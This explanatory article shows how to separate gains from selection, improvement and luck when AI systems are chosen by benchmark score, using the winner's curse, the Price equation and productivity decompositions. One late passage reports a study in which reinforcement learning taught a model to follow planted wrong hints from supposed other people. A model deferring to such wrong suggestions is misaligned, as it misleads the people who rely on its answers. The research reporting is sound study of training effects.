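# Separating selection from improvement when AI models are chosen by benchmark score

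## Why the chosen system scores higher

Developers of AI systems make many more versions than they release. They vary the training data, settings and written instructions, test each version, and keep the one with the best score. That score is higher than a typical version's, and often higher than that of the system it replaces. The rise has up to three sources: the developers may have found a better system among those they already had, they may have improved a system, for instance by training it further, or the system they kept may have been lucky on the test. All three raise the same score, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

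### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 software engineering tasks, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark score as the outcome of an experiment. If the benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a much larger pool of similar, unseen questions, another draw would have given a somewhat different score. So would a second run on the same questions, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can fail a task that it solved before.

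A system's true score is the average it would get over unlimited fresh questions and repeated runs, under fixed test conditions. Its measured score is its result on one finite test. The difference between the two is error, which can be positive or negative. For example, a system with a true score of 80% will often score a point or two above or below that on a test of 500 unrelated questions. Gaps between competing systems are often no larger than this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, re-analyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant.

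*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to know how a model did on those particular questions. Most people who consult a benchmark want to know how the model will do on work that is new to it, so they need its generalized accuracy, or true score.

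Fixed test conditions matter too, because a model is usually tested in a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory. The same model can solve more tasks in a better harness, so a true score describes the model and its harness together.

Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and developers periodically save a copy, called a checkpoint. Some of the systems they choose between are checkpoints of the same model. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and another at the end, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates from each training run.

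Developers choose among candidate systems by scoring them all on a selection set and using those scores to decide which one to keep. A held-out set consists of questions that played no part in choosing or training the system. Whether a set is held out therefore depends on how it has been used, and keeping the questions secret is not enough. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that began in July 2026, tests volunteers' models in a closed environment on data that the developers cannot see. This guards against models having been trained on the questions. But a developer who submitted five models to such a test and kept the best would be using it as a selection set. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) make this point about private benchmarks in general. The overstatement they study comes from the chance draw of questions, and secrecy does not remove it.

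### Better, improved or lucky

A teacher needs one contestant for a quiz competition and gives twelve pupils a twenty-question quiz. The class averages 12 correct answers, and one girl gets 17. Suppose she then takes many similar quizzes and averages 15. Three points of her five-point lead over the class are real, and the teacher gained them by picking her instead of a pupil at random. She got the other two because the first quiz happened to contain questions that suited her.

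The teacher now coaches her for a month, and her average on fresh quizzes rises from 15 to 16, so the coaching has added one point. Comparing the 16 only with the 17 from before the coaching would suggest that the coaching did harm, while comparing it with the class average of 12 would suggest that it added four points.

In AI testing, the three points are called the selection effect, the part of a gain in true score that comes from keeping better systems and dropping worse ones. The one point is called the improvement effect, the part that comes from changing a system. The two points of luck belong to neither effect because they were never part of the girl's true score. Statisticians call the average amount of such luck in a chosen winner's score the winner's curse.

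Luck roughly cancels out across the whole class, since errors go up as often as down. But the teacher took the top score, and a pupil is more likely to come top on a day when the questions suit her. Xu and colleagues describe the same pattern on leaderboards, where among models of equal ability, those near the top have inflated scores and those near the bottom have deflated ones. The effect grows with the number of candidates and with how close together they are, and Xu and colleagues argue that public rankings of language models now contain many closely matched models.

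Choosing by a noisy score is still usually better than choosing at random. The girl really was better than her classmates, but by less than the gap between their scores.

### Where the question arises

In the simplest case, a developer keeps one checkpoint from a finished training run. Choosing among the checkpoints does not change any of them. Without testing, the developer would have kept the last checkpoint. The difference in score between the chosen checkpoint and the last one can therefore reflect selection and luck, but not improvement. If the developer instead compared the chosen checkpoint with the model before training, the difference would also include the effects of training.

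Chang and colleagues looked at 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning, mostly for mathematics, in which a model trains further on example answers. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. They then split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, a lead too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. These were short runs on small amounts of data, and selection would produce a larger real gain if the checkpoints differed more in true score.

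The same question arises, with higher stakes, when a developer chooses which model to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer near the end of a project typically has several variants of a model, which are roughly equal in overall quality but stronger on different tasks. A clear lead on a public ranking can decide which one becomes the official release. Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and counted 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before releasing Llama 4.

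To see how such testing can affect scores when the variants don't differ, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap. A developer free to publish only the higher score would have gained 17 points from luck alone. The researchers also submitted two different variants, which scored 1059 and 1097. That larger gap may reflect both the selection of a better model and luck, but two scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

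Improvement contributes to the higher score when a developer uses what it learned from one round of testing to train the next round of candidates. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model had improved at Arena-style questions, but a true score always refers to a particular pool of questions, and a gain on one pool need not carry over to another.

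Unlike a developer, a leaderboard reader trains nothing, so choosing the top entry involves only selection and luck. The entry is probably better than most, and its score is probably too high. Changes in the top score over time also reflect improvement, because developers build new models and harnesses between records. Xu and colleagues examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, two of which shared the lead at 79.2%, and estimated that the leading score was 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Some of those seven record-breakers may well have been better than their predecessors, whose scores also included luck, but such small rises are weak evidence that they were.

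In the remaining case, a program chooses the system. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) describe systems that edit parts of themselves and keep the edits that score better. These parts may be a model's instructions, an agent's memory and tools, or program code. In each round, the system proposes one or more changes to its current version, the incumbent, and scores the changed versions on a selection set. A changed version that beats the incumbent replaces it, and the next round starts from there. A system and the earlier systems it was made from form a lineage.

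All three sources can operate in every round of such a loop. An edit may improve the system, the loop may pick the best of several edits, and the winner may have been lucky on the questions used to score it, which are often the same small set each time. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions after examining its failures, with a selection set of only 16 questions. On a task of sorting questions by type, the selection score rose by 38.8 points, while accuracy on 600 held-out questions rose by 19.2, so about half of the reported gain existed only on those 16 questions. (GEPA's developers report their published results on separate test sets, so the inflation affects the score that steers the program, not their claims for it.) The held-out figure removes the luck but still combines selection and improvement, because every edit the loop keeps has both changed the system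 and been selected for its score.

### What depends on the answer

Selection can't do better than the best available candidate. A developer who has already found the best of 27 variants will gain nothing by testing the same 27 again. In the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the checkpoint with the highest score on the full test beat the last checkpoint by 0.97 points. Luck inflates that figure, so even a perfect choice would probably have gained less.

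Improvement has no such built-in limit, because each improved system can be the starting point for the next change. This difference matters when extrapolating from rising scores. If the rise came from training better systems, the same process could continue it, but if it came from testing more variants of much the same system, scores will level off unless the developers produce new kinds of candidates. Improvement can also stall or reverse. Hu and Tang found that, after the first rewrite of a short instruction, most further rewrites made their systems worse.

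A hospital or bank that adopts a model for its score will ask it new questions, and the two points the model gained by luck on the test won't carry over to them. A worse outcome is that selection can keep a system that is no better than the one it started with. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA on school mathematics problems, again with 16 selection questions, it kept a program that scored 6.2 points higher on the selection questions but 0.9 points lower on held-out questions.

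The remedy depends on why the chosen system scores higher. More test questions reduce luck and make selection more reliable, but they don't widen a narrow range of candidates. A better training method is wasted if a noisy test leads developers to discard the best model from that method.

Researchers in other fields met these problems first. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. A 1971 study by Capen and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite, dealt with bidders who win because they have overestimated the value of what is for sale. By then, animal breeders had long used a rule, which Hu and Tang adapt, for how much of the advantage of selected parents reaches their offspring. In evolutionary theory, the Price equation gives an exact division of the change in a population's average into selection and change from parent to offspring. Economists similarly divide the growth of an industry's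 productivity between firms that become more productive and productive firms that take business from the rest.

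## Defining and calculating the two effects

Suppose a developer has four systems and knows their true scores, 60, 64, 68 and 72, so luck plays no part. (Real scores contain errors, but the definitions are easier to see without them.) The developer can also train any of the systems further. Training would help the weaker systems more than the stronger ones, as this invented example shows:

| System | Score now | Gain from training | Score after training |
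| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| B | 64 | 5 | 69 |
| C | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| D | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Average | 66 | 4.25 | 70.25 |

The developer keeps D and trains it to a score of 74, which is 8 points above the original average of 66. Some of the 8 points came from choosing D and some from training it, but we can divide them in more than one reasonable way.

### Choosing a baseline

The selection effect is the difference in score between the chosen system and the one the developer would have had without choosing. If the developer would otherwise have taken one of the four at random, the comparison is between D and the average candidate, and the selection effect is 72 − 66 = 6 points.

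But if the four systems are checkpoints from one training run, the developer would normally have kept the last one. Choosing D therefore gained 4 points if the last checkpoint was C, and nothing if it was D itself. The baseline also matters in the real training runs that Chang and colleagues studied, where the best checkpoint was typically much further ahead of the worst one than of the last.

A company that already uses a system would compare D with that incumbent. If the incumbent scores 70 and is unrelated to the four candidates, replacing it with D gains 2 points, all from selection. If the four candidates are instead edited copies of the incumbent, their average of 66 is 4 points below its score, so the typical edit made the system worse. Picking the best of the four then added 6 points, for a net gain of 2. Someone who attributed those 2 points to improvement would wrongly conclude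 that the edits usually helped.

All of these baselines are legitimate, but a selection effect means little unless the developer says which one it is measured against. The calculations below use the average candidate as the baseline.

### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. Here the population consists of AI systems, and their descendants are the versions that the developer carries forward.

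Let z be a system's score and w be how much the developer carries the system forward. The value of w is 0 if the developer drops the system, 1 if the developer keeps it, and more than 1 if several new versions start from it. E(...) means the average over all the original systems.

Before selection, the average score is mean(z). Afterwards, each system's score has become z + change in z, and the system counts in proportion to its w. To get the new average, multiply each new score by w, average the results, and divide by the average w:

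new mean = E(w × (z + change in z)) / mean(w)

Now subtract the old mean, and keep the old scores apart from the changes in them:

change in mean = [E(w × z) / mean(w) − mean(z)] + E(w × change in z) / mean(w)

The part in square brackets is the same as E(w × z) − mean(w) × mean(z), all divided by mean(w). That difference is the definition of a covariance, written Cov(w, z), which is positive when systems with higher scores tend to have a higher w. Substituting it gives the Price equation:

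change in mean = Cov(w, z) / mean(w) + E(w × change in z) / mean(w)

Biologists call the covariance part selection and the remaining part transmission, because the remaining part covers changes in a trait between parent and offspring. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, points out that each parent's change is weighted by that parent's w, so a parent with few offspring adds little to the transmission part.

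In the example, w is 0 for A, B and C and 1 for D, so mean(w) is 0.25. The average of w × z is 72 / 4 = 18. Subtracting 0.25 × 66 = 16.5 leaves a covariance of 1.5, and dividing by mean(w) gives a selection effect of 6. The average of w × change in z is 2 / 4 = 0.5, and dividing by 0.25 again gives an improvement effect of 2. The two effects add up to the full gain of 8.

The equation also works when the developer keeps more than one system. Suppose the next round starts with one trained copy of C and three trained copies of D. The new average is 73.5, a gain of 7.5 points. Selection accounts for 5 of those points and improvement for 2.5.

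The derivation doesn't depend on how the systems work or why the developer chose them. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes the equation as a rearranged definition of the change in an average. The equation therefore holds for any set of scores, but it can't predict the next round, and researchers disagree about whether its parts identify causes.

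### The cross term

D gained only 2 points from training, while the four systems would have gained 4.25 on average. The Price equation's transmission part contains both facts, and one more step separates them. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so:

E(w × change in z) / mean(w) = mean(change in z) + Cov(w, change in z) / mean(w)

Frank takes the same step in his 2025 paper, with w scaled so that its average is one. In the example, the average improvement is 4.25, and the covariance part, called the cross term, is 2 − 4.25 = −2.25. The cross term is the part of a gain that arises because the chosen systems improve more, or less, than the average system would have. A negative cross term could mean that the strongest systems have less room left to improve, but we can't tell from the arithmetic alone.

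The gain of 8 now has three parts: 6 from selection, 4.25 from average improvement, and a cross term of −2.25. Most people want only two numbers, so they have to add the cross term to one or both of the other parts.

| How the gain is divided | Selection | Improvement | Cross term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select first, then improve | 6 | 2 | included in improvement |
| Improve first, then select | 3.75 | 4.25 | included in selection |
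| Average of the two orders | 4.875 | 3.125 | half in each |
| Cross term kept separate | 6 | 4.25 | −2.25 |

If selection comes first, choosing D raises the score from the candidates' average of 66 to 72, and training D then raises it to 74. If improvement comes first, training all four candidates raises their average from 66 to 70.25, and choosing D then raises the score to 74. Selection accounts for less of the gain in the second case because training narrows D's lead over the average from 6 points to 3.75.

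These are two ways of accounting for the same result, and both end at 74 because D is the best system before and after training. But the order in which the developer actually does the work can change the result. If training added 8 points to C instead of 4, C would reach 76 and overtake D. A developer who trained all four systems before choosing would find C but would need four training runs, while one who chose first would train only D and stop at 74.

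The methods also differ in what the developer must know. To calculate the effects by selecting first, the developer needs D's scores before and after training and the other systems' scores before training. Calculating the average improvement of 4.25 also requires the gains of A, B and C, which the developer dropped and would not normally train. To estimate that average, the developer would have to train some of the dropped systems anyway, ideally a random sample.

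### Firms that grow, close and open

Economists separate the same two effects for whole industries. They define an industry's productivity as the average productivity of its firms or plants, weighted by each one's share of output or employment. A firm's change in share corresponds to a system's w.

The formula in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) has a "within" part, a "between" part and a cross term for continuing plants. The within part multiplies each plant's productivity growth by its initial share. The between part multiplies each plant's change in share by how far its initial productivity was above or below the industry average. The cross term multiplies each plant's change in share by its productivity growth.

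If each of the four systems starts with a share of one quarter, D ends with the entire share, and all four training gains are available, the formula gives a within effect of 4.25, a between effect of 6 and a cross term of −2.25. The Price equation gives the same values when the cross term is kept separate.

Foster and colleagues also use a second formula, closely related to one that Griliches and Regev had applied to Israeli industry. It multiplies each plant's productivity growth by its average share over the period, and its change in share by its average productivity. This splits the cross term equally between the other two parts. In the example, improvement is 3.125 and selection is 4.875, which are the averages of the results from the two orders.

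The choice of formula can change the apparent source of growth. In US manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, productivity relative to all inputs grew by 10.24% in the average industry. With the cross term separate, Foster and colleagues attribute 48% of this growth to growth within continuing plants, −8% to shifts of share between them, 34% to the cross term and 26% to plants opening and closing. With averaged shares, growth within plants accounts for 65%, shifts between them for 10%, and openings and closures for 25%. Griliches and Regev (1992), in *Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry*, concluded that most productivity growth between 1979 and 1988 came from changes within firms. Reports of such conclusions should always state the formula used.

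Foster and colleagues prefer to keep the cross term separate, because averaged shares mix some of the shift between plants into the growth within them. But they also note that averaging reduces the effect of measurement error. If a plant overstates its workers' hours in one year, its share of hours looks too high and its output per hour too low. Together these errors produce a negative cross term even if neither quantity really changed. The same thing can happen with AI systems when a lucky score is used both to select a system and as its "before" score, as the girl's 17 would have been in the quiz example.

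A negative cross term can also be real. In the American steel industry, the cross term for output per hour was −23%, which Foster and colleagues connect to restructuring in which plants shed workers and became much more productive. The average steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985.

### Dropped systems and newcomers

A plant that has closed has no later productivity to measure. Similarly, a developer who drops A, B and C without training them has no later scores for those models, which affects the cross term in particular.

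Foster and colleagues handle a closed plant by comparing its productivity with the industry's initial average. Closing a below-average plant counts as a gain. Applied to the example, with only D surviving, their formula gives:

- 0.5 for improvement within D, because D's 2 points count at its initial share of one quarter
- 4.5 for D's growing share
- 1.5 for the cross term
- 1.5 for dropping A, B and C

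The total is still 8, but the cross term has changed from −2.25, when all the training gains were available, to +1.5. The positive sign could be misread as showing that D improved more than the others would have, when on average it improved less. With A, B and C dropped, the formula leaves out their potential gains, which has the same effect as assuming that training would have added nothing to them. The two-part totals are safer. D's growing share and the dropped systems together give 6 points for selection, while the within part and the cross term together give 2 for improvement.

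The method in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) gives those totals directly. The survivors' contribution is the change in their own average score, which for D is 74 − 72 = 2 points. The dropped systems' contribution is their share of the pool multiplied by how far their average was below the survivors' at the start. A, B and C made up three quarters of the pool and averaged 64, 8 points below D, so dropping them added 0.75 × 8 = 6 points.

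Newcomers are harder to handle with the Price equation. Borgstede (2023) explains in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* that the standard form requires every descendant to have exactly one parent. A model that another company has built from scratch has no parent among the original systems, and a model made by merging two others has two. Borgstede's generalised equation allows links of any weight between parents and descendants, so a merged model could count half towards each of its parents. But the generalised equation still has only two parts, and neither isolates the contribution of newcomers.

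The productivity formulas isolate the effect of newcomers by comparing them with a reference level, but each formula uses a different level. Suppose the pool ends with two systems of equal weight, the trained D at 74 and a newcomer at 72. The average has risen from 66 to 73, a gain of 7 points. Foster and colleagues' main formula compares the newcomer with the starting average of 66. The Griliches and Regev formula, as Melitz and Polanec set it out, uses the midpoint between the starting and final averages, 69.5. Melitz and Polanec's own formula uses the final level of the surviving systems, here D's score of 74.

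| Formula | Surviving system | Dropped systems | Newcomer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foster and colleagues | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Griliches and Regev | 1.625 | 4.125 | 1.25 | 7 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 2 | 6 | −1 | 7 |

The first two formulas give the newcomer a positive contribution even though the final average would have been 74 without it. Melitz and Polanec argue that this is a bias. They imagine an economy in which all firms are equally productive and grow at the same rate, while some firms close and identical new ones replace them. This turnover doesn't affect growth, and their formula gives it a net contribution of zero. The other two formulas attribute part of the firms' growth to turnover.

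In their data from Slovenia, where manufacturing grew quickly after economic reforms, labour productivity rose by 50.3 log points (a logarithmic measure of percentage growth) between 1995 and 2000. New firms contributed 9.9 of these points under Foster and colleagues' formula and 4.1 under Griliches and Regev's, but −2.3 under Melitz and Polanec's own, because new firms were less productive than surviving ones. For the single year from 1995 to 1996, all three formulas gave between −2 and −3 points. The results diverged as the survivors' productivity grew. Scores on many AI benchmarks have also risen fast, so the choice of formula would also affect the results of a study of a leaderboard over a year or two.

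### Matching the formula to the question

A developer who wants to know whether testing the candidates was worthwhile should calculate the selection effect first, with the system it would otherwise have kept as the baseline. In the example, if C was the default, testing gained 4 points before any further training. The calculation needs only scores from the dropped systems, and it doesn't need A's or B's when C is the baseline.

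Someone deciding whether to use a training method on other models needs the average improvement instead. D's gain of 2 points is little guide to what the method would do for a system like A. The average of 4.25 does not show what the method would do for the next strong candidate, but the cross term helps because it measures how far the chosen systems' gains depart from the average. Calculating the average and the cross term requires training systems that the developer would not have kept.

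Averaging the two orders treats selection and improvement alike, which helps when a report must give one number for each and there is no reason to prefer either order. But the averaged numbers don't correspond to anything the developer could do. Choosing D over the average candidate gains 6 points before training or 3.75 after it, and no choice among these systems gains the average of those two figures, 4.875.

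Melitz and Polanec's formula is the best fit for a leaderboard, or any other pool that systems enter and leave. The survivors' contribution is the change that would have occurred if nobody had entered or left, and the newcomers' contribution is the difference they make to the final average. The formula can also divide the survivors' contribution further, which matters when several survive with different weights. For example, if a company runs five models and gradually sends more of its customers' requests to the better ones, the formula separates the rise in the models' simple average from the gain due to shifting requests. In Slovenia, by this formula, shifts towards more productive surviving firms added 12 points to labour productivity, more than double what the other two formulas gave.

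### Selection among one model's answers

The Price equation can also be applied inside a single model instead of to a population of whole systems. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and each training step makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The population is all possible pairs of a prompt and an answer, each weighted by its probability. For each pair, w is the probability after a training step divided by the probability before it. Instead of a score, z measures a trait, the paper's term for any property of the answer that the researchers want to follow.

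Suppose the trait z is whether an answer is correct, so its average is the model's accuracy. A particular answer to a particular question is right or wrong whichever version of the model produces it, so its z never changes. The transmission term is therefore zero, and selection accounts for the whole change in accuracy.

Whether training counts as improvement or selection depends on the population. In the four-system example, training D counted as improvement because it changed one member of the population. When the population is D's possible answers, the same training counts as selection because it makes good answers more common and bad ones rarer. Frank's 2011 article explains the same point in biology, where selection among the individuals in a group appears as transmission when the comparison is between groups. A claim that a gain came from selection is therefore incomplete unless it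 specifies what was selected.

Soubki and colleagues are mainly interested in traits that nobody meant to reward. If such a trait is common in highly rewarded answers, training spreads it too. They call this hitchhiking. To test it, they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, supposedly from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers then tested each model on 512 questions, asking each question twice with a different wrong hint each time.

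After training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, and models trained without hints, followed hardly any. Training did not directly reward following hints, but where the hints were often right, answers that followed them were often correct.

The researchers estimated the selection part of the equation from samples of the models' answers and added up the results over training. On a scale where 1 means the models always switch to the suggested wrong answer, the estimated change was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly. This agreement shows that a limited sample of answers can be enough to calculate the selection part accurately. It is not evidence for a theory of how training works, because the equation holds by definition. Soubki and colleagues present the equation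 as a way to account for changes between existing checkpoints, and say that forecasting the rest of a training run would need further assumptions.

The transmission part is harder to interpret when the trait is inside the model. Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present in a model's internal activity by looking for a particular pattern of numbers. Training may change the pattern the model uses for that concept. The measured trait then changes even for the same prompt and answer, so the transmission part is no longer zero, but it is unclear whether the model now uses the concept less or only represents it differently. To follow the concept through training, researchers may have to find its pattern again at every checkpoint.

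Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring 15 internal features at the twelfth layer of a model with 2 billion parameters and training only the layers after it. The features for any given prompt and answer could not change, so the transmission part was again zero. Over 20 training steps on school mathematics problems, the estimated and observed changes from one step to the next had a correlation of 0.98. They acknowledge that freezing layers this way may be impractical in realistic training.

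## Estimating the error in the scores

The example with four systems did not account for chance. Before dividing a real gain into selection and improvement, developers need to know how much chance could have affected the scores.

### Four sources of random error

A model has some chance of answering each question correctly, perhaps 95% on an easy question and 10% on a hard one. Its true score is the average of these chances over all possible questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the error from sampling questions "data noise" and the error from sampling the model's answers "prediction noise".

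Miller shows that the two add up. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

variance of score = (variance of the chances between questions + average variance of one answer / K) / n

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, the variance of one answer is p × (1 − p). Miller works through a case in which these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance in the chances across questions is then 1/12, and the average variance of a single answer is 1/6. On 500 questions, a single run has a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 2.2 percentage points. Averaging four runs lowers it to 1.6 points, but more runs can't bring it below 1.3 because every run uses the same questions. Adding new questions reduces the error from both sources.

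To estimate the two parts, a developer can run the model K times on each question and record whether each answer was right. The share of runs in which the model gets a question right estimates its chance on that question. Averaging share × (1 − share) over all questions, and multiplying by K / (K − 1), gives the answer variance. The question part is the variance of the shares between questions, minus the answer variance divided by K. This subtraction is needed because the shares are also affected by luck. Wang compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers to each question. Leaving out the subtraction made the estimate of the question part wrong by about 70%.

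Some researchers instead run the whole test a few times and report how much the total varies. This misses the question part of the error completely and estimates the answer part poorly. In a simulation by Wang with five runs of 100 questions, the variance of such estimates was about 500 times that of estimates made question by question.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, doesn't solve the problem either. The model then gives the same answer to a borderline question each time, right or wrong, so luck still affects the score, but averaging repeated answers can no longer remove it. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about program code, Wang found more answer noise than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the reverse at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both.

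The other two sources are the random initial values a training run starts from and the random order of its data. Both depend on a number called the seed, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. To measure this variation, a developer must train several models with the same recipe and different seeds. They can't estimate it from one model's answers, because a seed can raise or lower performance on all the questions together.

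Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, even late in training, when the model is changing slowly. A small change can flip the model's answer to a question if two answers were almost equally likely. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters.

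Whether score differences due to training count as error depends on what the developer wants to know. A model from a lucky seed may really be better than models trained the same way with other seeds, and in that case the developer gains by choosing it for release. But someone comparing two training recipes must treat the seed's effect as error, because the next run will have a different seed. A checkpoint's lead over its neighbours can also be partly real and partly tied to the particular questions. A real lead should reappear on new questions, but in the runs Chang and colleagues studied, the chosen checkpoint's lead almost vanished.

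| Source of variation | Effect of repeated test runs | Effect of adding new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions drawn | None | Reduces it |
| Sampling of answers | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Training seed | None on real differences between the models | None on real differences between the models |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | Reduces only the part from answer sampling | Reduces all but the real differences |

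### The standard error of a score and of a difference

For a single run of n unrelated questions, the standard error of an accuracy p is:

standard error = sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 66% to 74%.

The formula understates the error when questions come in related groups, because a model that gets one question about a passage wrong is more likely to get the others wrong too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model's DROP score when he treated the questions as unrelated, and 1.34 points when he allowed for the groups.

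Choosing between systems requires the error of a difference. Suppose system A answers 356 of 500 questions correctly (71.2%) and system B answers 345 (69.0%). On 43 questions only A is right, and on 32 only B is right, so they differ in correctness on 75 questions, or 15%. Subtract B's mark from A's on each question. The result is 1, −1 or 0, and its average is the difference in accuracy, d. Its square is 1 wherever the systems differ and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is q, the share of questions on which they differ. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives:

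standard error of the difference = sqrt((q − d²) / n)

Here q is 0.15 and d is 0.022, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95% interval for A's lead of 2.2 points runs from −1.2 to 5.6, so B could still be the better system. This is called a paired comparison because it matches the two systems' answers question by question.

An unpaired comparison adds the variances of the two accuracies as if the systems had taken separate tests, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. If A's lead and the share of differing answers stayed the same, the paired comparison would need about 1,200 questions to distinguish the lead from zero, and the unpaired one about 3,300.

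Leaderboards often publish only total scores, so readers can't calculate q. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. A typical pair of models near 70% accuracy therefore differs on about 21% of questions. A and B are more alike than most pairs, as two versions of one model might be. This approximation is less accurate on multiple-choice tests when models score little better than guessing.

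### Why shared errors cancel

The paired error is smaller because some of the luck in the test affects both systems. If the test happens to be easy, both score too high, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared excess. Only luck that differs between candidates, such as a question that happens to suit one of them, can change their order or the gaps between their scores. In Miller's formula, the reduction in error from pairing grows with the covariance between the two models' chances of answering each question correctly, so it is larger when the same questions are hard for both.

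When two models answer the same questions, a paired comparison cancels the difficulty they share, and most of the remaining error often comes from sampling the answers. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the question part of the paired standard error on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of the answer part. Repeated runs are therefore especially useful for comparing closely related models. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, two models typically need to be 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to find a significant difference. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and a paired comparison that also averages many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

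Shared errors do matter when two scores come from different tests. If the chosen system scores 74% on the selection set and 71% on a held-out set, the drop may be due to luck in the selection, or the held-out questions may be harder. Testing another system on both sets, one that wasn't chosen for its score, would help distinguish these explanations. If the held-out set is harder, that system's score should fall too.

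### Estimating reliability

A standard error describes one score or one difference. To judge how well a test can rank a whole group of candidates, the developer also needs to know how much their true scores differ. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores between systems that reflects differences in true score:

reliability = (observed variance − error variance) / observed variance

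A table showing which system answered which question correctly is enough to estimate it:

1. Calculate each system's accuracy, and then the variance of these accuracies between systems.
2. For every pair of systems, calculate (q − d²) / n. Average the results over all pairs and halve the average, because each difference contains the errors of two systems. This is the error variance.
3. Subtract the error variance from the observed variance and divide by the observed variance.

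Suppose 20 candidates score around 70% on 500 questions, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the observed variance is 4. If pairs of candidates typically differ on 15% of questions, the average in step 2 is about 3 and the error variance is half that, 1.5. The remaining 2.5 is variance in true scores, so the reliability is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

The standard error of a single accuracy is the wrong measure here because it includes luck that all the candidates share, which can't make their scores differ. It gives an error variance of 4.2, more than the whole observed variance, and would suggest that the candidates don't differ at all.

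Reliability also shows how much further testing would help. Using 2,000 questions instead of 500 would reduce the error variance from 1.5 to about 0.4 and raise reliability to 0.87. If randomness in sampling the models' answers caused 1.0 of the original 1.5, unlimited repeated runs on the same 500 questions would raise reliability only to 0.83.

A test can be reliable for one group of candidates and nearly useless for another. With an error variance of 1.5, reliability would be above 0.98 on a leaderboard where true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.14 among checkpoints whose true scores have a standard deviation of half a point. A benchmark known for separating strong models from weak ones may therefore be little help in choosing a checkpoint.

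The estimate is uncertain when there are few candidates. With ten, the standard error of the observed variance is nearly half its size. Subtracting the error variance can produce a negative number, which means that the test provides no evidence of differences in true score. Ignoring groups of related questions also usually makes the error variance too small and the reliability too high.

### Signal and noise during training

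Heineman and colleagues studied a similar ratio for a common decision, choosing training data. Training a large model on every possible dataset is too expensive, so developers train small models and choose the dataset that produces the best one. This helps only if the datasets would rank in the same order for large models.

The study covered 465 models (375 according to its abstract) and 30 benchmarks. For the main experiment, the researchers used models with 60 million to a billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the two ranked in the same order with the small models as with the largest ones. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that did.

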